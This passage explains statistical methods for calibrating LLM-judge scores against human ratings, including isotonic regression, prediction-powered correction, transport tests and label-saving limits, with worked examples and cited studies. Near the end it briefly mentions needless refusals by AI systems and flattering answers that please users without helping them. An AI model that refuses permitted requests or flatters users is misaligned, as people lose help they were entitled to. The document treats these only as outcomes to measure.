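Isotonic regression can use human ratings to calibrate judge scores. It replaces each judge grade with the average human rating of the answers that received it, and merges neighbouring grades whenever the higher grade would get a lower value. If answers graded 6, 7 and 8 have average human ratings of 5.0, 6.5 and 6.3, grade 6 becomes 5.0 and grades 7 and 8 both become about 6.4.

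A quantile map matches percentiles instead. If 40% of the judge's scores are 8 or lower and 40% of the human ratings are 5 or lower, the map converts a judge score of 8 to a 5.

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 calibration methods on five datasets with human ratings from 1 to 5. Fourteen of the methods brought four judges' scores significantly closer to the human ratings. The typical rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration. Calibration that keeps the scores in the same order can't change this correlation, so it can't improve how a judge ranks answers.

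*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of how calibration can put judges on a shared scale without making them informative. It used 32 conversations between people to fit an adjustment to the mean and spread of each judge's scores, then applied these adjustments to recordings of customers talking to voice assistants or human agents. The judges' score distributions became three to five times as similar to one another. But always choosing the shorter of two conversations picked the one people thought more successful 65% of the time, and most judges did no better.

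The choice of map from judge scores to human ratings can also change the size of a gap between models. Suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, judge scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Two models' judge scores differ by 1 point.

| Map | Human points per judge point | Calibrated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | 1 | 1.0 |
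| Match the mean and spread | 1.5 / 1 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Predict human ratings by linear regression | 0.5 × 1.5 / 1 = 0.75 | 0.75 |

A quantile map gives the same result as the second row if the two distributions have the same shape. Isotonic regression gives roughly the same result as the third row if the relation between the scores is nearly linear.

The second and third gaps differ by a factor of two, and either could be wrong. Regression shrinks differences because an unusually high score for one answer is partly luck. This makes sense when predicting the rating of a single answer, but luck mostly cancels in an average over hundreds of answers, so regression can make the gap between two models too small. Matching the spread makes the gap too large if the human ratings contain proportionally more random noise than the judge's scores, because the map then stretches the judge's scores to match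 a spread that is partly noise. To find out which map gives the more accurate gap, the researcher needs human ratings of answers from both models.

### Correcting the average directly

With those ratings, the researcher doesn't need a map at all. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a model's average score:

corrected average = judge's average on unlabelled answers + average of (human rating − judge score) on labelled answers

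The second term estimates how far the judge's scores are from human ratings, and adding it removes the bias if the labelled answers are a random sample.

In this invented example, the correction overturns a null result. A judge gives the treated and untreated models the same average score, 7.5, on 1,000 prompts. People then rate both models' answers to another 100 prompts. Their ratings average 0.6 points below the judge's for the untreated model and 0.1 points below for the treated model, perhaps because the intervention made answers briefer and the judge undervalues brevity.

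| | Untreated | Treated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Human rating minus judge score | −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Corrected average | 6.9 | 7.4 | +0.5 |

If the judge's gap varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the judge's 95% interval runs from about −0.09 to +0.09, which looks like firm evidence of no effect. If the difference between the human gap and the judge's gap also has a standard deviation of 1.5, the corrected interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, which is wider but centred on the right value.

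The researcher must estimate the human-minus-judge difference separately for each model, because applying the same difference to both would leave the gap between their scores unchanged. In the pass/fail example, the judge overrates the untreated model by 5 points and the treated one by 2, so subtracting 5 from both would leave the gap at 7 points instead of the correct 10.

This method works even if the judge's scores aren't evenly spaced, because it estimates the average human rating and uses those scores only to make the estimate more precise.

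The correction can also remove a false effect. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a judge whose "substantial agreement" with people would usually count as validation, but whose raw scores produced a highly significant result that was entirely false. In the paper's simulations, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, such false positives were most likely when agreement was almost perfect. One likely reason is that a consistent judge's scores vary less, so a bias of the same size is more likely to be statistically significant. Suppose a judge favours the treated model by 0.2 points for no good reason. With 100 prompts, this bias is one standard error if the paired score differences have a standard deviation of 2, but 2.5 standard errors if the standard deviation is 0.8.

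Arawjo's software, *evalstats*, applies the correction to nine common tests, including rank-based ones such as the Mann-Whitney test, and requires at least 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human ratings is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

### A large test with five systems

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) combines a calibration map with a correction of this kind. In its experiment, five systems answered the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system designed to give confusing, low-quality answers. GPT-4.1-nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5, at about 16 times the cost, was the reference. The experiment therefore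 shows how well a cheap LLM can stand in for an expensive one, but not for people.

The main method fits an isotonic map from judge scores to reference labels, using a sample of answers that have both. A version with an extra step lets the map also depend on answer length. Landesberg and Narayan repeated the analysis 50 times for each combination of sample size and share of reference labels. The first two rows of the table exclude the deliberately unhelpful system.

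| | Raw scores | Calibrated | Calibrated, with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in a system's average (scale from 0 to 1) | 0.083 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| 95% intervals that contain the reference average | 0% | about 95% | about 95% |
| Pairs of systems in the right order | 90.9% | 91.8% | 94.4% |

The raw intervals always missed because they allow only for sampling error. The calibrated intervals also allow for uncertainty in the map by refitting it on many random resamples of the data.

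The 0% success rate is for intervals around one system's average, so it doesn't show that the gaps between systems are wrong. If GPT-4.1-nano scored every system eight points too high out of 100, all of its intervals could miss even though every gap was exactly right. The last row is more relevant to comparisons. The raw scores already put most pairs in the right order, and calibration alone barely changed that. Adding length helped more, presumably because length bias differs between systems and so doesn't cancel.

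Landesberg and Narayan use a "transport test" to check whether a map fitted on one system works for another. They collect reference scores for some of the new system's answers and test whether the calibrated scores are right on average. The reseeded model, the model with the new system prompt and the larger model all passed. The unhelpful system failed because its calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on average. The estimated gap between it and any other system would have been wrong by about that amount, almost a third of the scale.

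Landesberg and Narayan conclude that the judge still ranked the systems correctly, because the worst system's corrected score was about 0.48 and the others scored about 0.75. Those figures don't quite support the conclusion. A corrected score of 0.48 implies an uncorrected score of 0.79, which would have put the worst system first. If 0.48 is instead the uncorrected score, the ranking was right and the corrected score was about 0.17.

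Passing the test doesn't prove that a gap is right either. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per system. If the errors on single answers have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, their average over 100 labels has a standard error of 2 points. So the test would usually miss a 2-point bias, which may be as large as the effect of an intervention.

They also compared their method with the error-rate correction on 9,999 pairwise comparisons. Their method gave intervals of ±1.5 percentage points. The error-rate correction gave about ±13.5, partly because it reduces each score to pass or fail, which discards information. But their method's estimates were off by 14 points when the labelled sample contained 30% or 70% wins instead of the true share of about 51%. The error-rate correction stayed within 1 point, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the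 share of wins in the sample.

### What calibration left uncorrected in the essays

Sunkavalli found that 12 judges differed greatly in severity on the Portuguese exam essays. He then calibrated each judge using up to 100 human-scored essays and checked the results on 400 others. He added this test after the pre-registered part of the study, so it is exploratory.

| Calibration with 100 essays | Typical error per essay, out of 1,000 |
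|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Subtract the judge's average error | 160 |
| Match the mean and spread | 154 |
| Quantile map | 178 |

Ten essays were enough to reduce the error to 167, which was most of the improvement. The quantile map did worse than the simpler methods because it has more to estimate and overfitted the small sample. Most of the error remained under every method. Part of it comes from unreliability in the human scores, and the rest from judges disagreeing with people about particular essays.

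Calibration was most useful for pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600 points, Nova Lite had wrongly failed 56% of all essays in the sample and wrongly passed 1%. Subtracting its average error reduced wrongful failures to 10% but raised wrongful passes to 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. Calibrating each version of a judge separately also removed the false 133-point decline between two versions of Claude Sonnet, leaving a typical error of 6.6 points.

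The first correction in the table adds a constant, so it leaves the gap between two models' scores unchanged if the same judge version scores both. Matching the spread can change the gap, but Sunkavalli had too few essays to tell whether the two corrections differ in accuracy. These results therefore support calibration for absolute scores and for changes of judge more than for the size of an intervention's effect.

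### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on what any unbiased correction can gain from a judge when both the human labels and the judge's verdicts are binary. If ρ is the correlation between them, the judge can be worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many human labels. A correlation of 0.5 is worth a third more labels, and a correlation of 0.7 about twice as many. Running the judge on more answers can't get round this limit, because the researcher still has to estimate the judge's bias from the human labels.

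They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. This condition can hold even for very accurate judges. Suppose people find 95% of a model's answers safe, and a judge agrees with people on 90% of the answers. A program that called every answer safe would agree with people 95% of the time but provide no information. High agreement is easy when nearly all the answers are good, as they usually are with a well-aligned model.

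In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings above a factor of two, and only when the strongest models judged much weaker ones. They also show that 85% agreement is compatible with a bias of 15 percentage points in either direction.

The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. For example, noticing that an answer insults the user may be easier than writing a good reply, so a judge could be far more accurate than the model it evaluates. The limit is also consistent with Landesberg and Narayan's report that their method ordered 99% of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of scoring every answer with GPT-5. They saved labels by fitting a map on one system and reusing it for the others, which is valid only if the map also holds for those systems.

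### Answers of known quality as fixed points

When human ratings are scarce, a researcher can have the judge grade answers whose quality is already known. The researcher could set the judge's score for a known wrong answer to 0 and its score for a known correct answer to 100, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. They could then express the gap between any two scores as a share of that range.

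The score gap between right and wrong answers depends on the grading conditions. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, supplying the solution widened this gap from 1.59 to 3.30 points on a five-point scale and raised the share of correct answers that received a 4 or 5 from 73.3% to 97.5%.

An intervention that adds 0.5 points would therefore cover 31% of the shorter distance between wrong and right answers and 15% of the longer one. The shorter distance is appropriate if the judge grades the models' answers without the solution. The study fixed its latent scale using ratings made with the solution, although the judges graded the other answers without it. This gave clearer fixed points but assumed that the judges used the scale the same way in both conditions. The software's checks on the statistical model found no problem, but they only show whether the estimates are stable, not whether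 this assumption holds.

Two fixed points set the zero and the unit of a scale but not the spacing of scores between those points, just as two marks on a thermometer don't ensure accurate readings between them if the tube is wider at one end. A researcher can add intermediate points by planting one, two or three errors in a correct answer. If the judge subtracts 2 points for the first error and half a point for each of the others, a gap of a given size represents fewer errors near the top of the scale than lower down. The researcher still has to decide whether the errors are equally serious.

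### Could a preference dataset provide the yardstick?

A preference dataset contains pairs of answers in which people judged one better than the other. One could use these pairs to calibrate judge scores by dividing an intervention's effect on the score by the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers. If the intervention adds 0.4 points and chosen answers score 0.8 points above rejected ones on average, the intervention would count as half of a typical preference.

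Dividing by the chosen-minus-rejected gap removes differences in the judges' severity and units, as long as their scores differ only by a constant offset and a scale factor. For example, if a second judge's score differences were all 50% larger, the gaps would be 0.6 and 1.2, and the ratio would still be one half. Readers can also look at a few of the pairs to see what a difference of 0.8 points looks like.

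The yardstick's length depends on which pairs the dataset includes, though. Wang and colleagues kept only the MT-Bench pairs on which people were unanimous. This would normally give a longer yardstick than a dataset full of close calls, so the same intervention would look smaller.

Disagreement among annotators shrinks the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers, which serves as the unit of measurement. Suppose the better answer in each pair scores exactly 1 point higher, but annotators choose it only 80% of the time. The average gap is then 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points. An intervention that adds 0.6 points would appear to be worth a whole preference, although it covers only 60% of the 1-point difference within each pair.

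Judge bias can also distort the yardstick. If the chosen answers are longer and the judge rewards length, the yardstick is too long, and the effect of an intervention that improves answers without lengthening them will look too small. If the chosen answers already score near the top of the scale, the ceiling makes the yardstick too short, and the effect of an intervention on a model that scores in the middle will look too large.

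Most importantly, annotators recorded only which answer they preferred. The gap could be 0.8 both in a dataset that compares two greetings and in one that compares safe with dangerous medical advice. Researchers could give the gap a meaning by showing people a treated and an untreated answer beside a chosen and a rejected one, and asking which pair shows the larger improvement. Without such comparisons, the ratio is useful for comparing several judges' results on one dataset, but not for comparing interventions across datasets.

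### What if the human ratings are ordinal too?

All of these corrections treat human ratings as the truth, but we have no more reason to think the steps between human grades are equal than the steps between a judge's scores. The corrected gap of 0.5 in the earlier example is a difference between average human ratings, so assigning different numbers to the human grades could change or even reverse it.

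There may also be no single right rating to calibrate to. Suppose raters use a rubric to judge whether replies to medical questions are "appropriately cautious", and one reply declines to name a dose and recommends a pharmacist. Two raters could disagree about this reply without either making a mistake, because one thinks caution means avoiding harm and passes it, while the other thinks caution means giving careful help and fails it.

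| | Acceptable on both readings | Acceptable on only one | Acceptable on neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Treated | 60% | 0% | 40% |

The intervention lowers the pass rate from 70% to 60% if the disputed replies count as passes, but raises it from 50% to 60% if they count as failures. If half the raters take each view and the researcher averages their ratings, the effect is zero. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a rule settles their disagreements, and their correction would reproduce whichever result the rule implies. More labels wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The researcher can report the result under both readings, or rewrite the rubric to say which one applies.

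Developers could respond to this objection by calibrating scores to people's behaviour instead of their ratings. For example, they could record how often users ask the same question again or how often programmers keep the suggested code. These rates have equal steps, as any pass rate does, because each percentage point represents the same share of cases. However, they measure behaviour rather than answer quality, and a flattering answer may keep users happy without helping them.

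When outcomes are available, they are a better basis for calibration than human ratings. In a further experiment, Landesberg and Narayan calibrated judge scores to whether computer programs passed their tests. With at least a tenth of the programs labelled, calibration reduced the error by 32% to 84% for systems that passed the transport test. GPT-4o-mini failed the transport test when it graded its own programs, because its calibrated scores were still 6.5 percentage points too high.

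Calibration requires more than a good correlation between score and outcome. For example, polite answers may generally score higher and satisfy users more, but an intervention that makes answers politer and less accurate could raise the score and lower satisfaction. Landesberg and Narayan call this the surrogate paradox, a term from medical statistics. The researcher therefore needs some outcomes from the model both with and without the intervention.

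When outcomes conflict, someone has to state how much each one matters. People can do this by saying what they would pay for an improvement, or by comparing harms directly. Suppose an intervention reduces dangerous answers from 3% to 1% of all replies but raises needless refusals from 5% to 15%. It prevents 2 dangerous answers per 100 replies but adds 10 needless refusals, so it is worthwhile only if one dangerous answer is worse than five needless refusals. People may disagree about that comparison, but they can't see that this is what they disagree about if a rubric combines both harms into a score from 1 to 10.

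The judge's task also becomes simpler, because it only has to classify each reply as dangerous, a needless refusal or neither, and researchers can measure its errors. Those errors still matter a great deal for rare events. If only 1% of replies are dangerous and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, most of its flags will be false alarms. People would have to check the flagged replies, and also a sample of the rest to estimate how many dangerous ones the judge missed.
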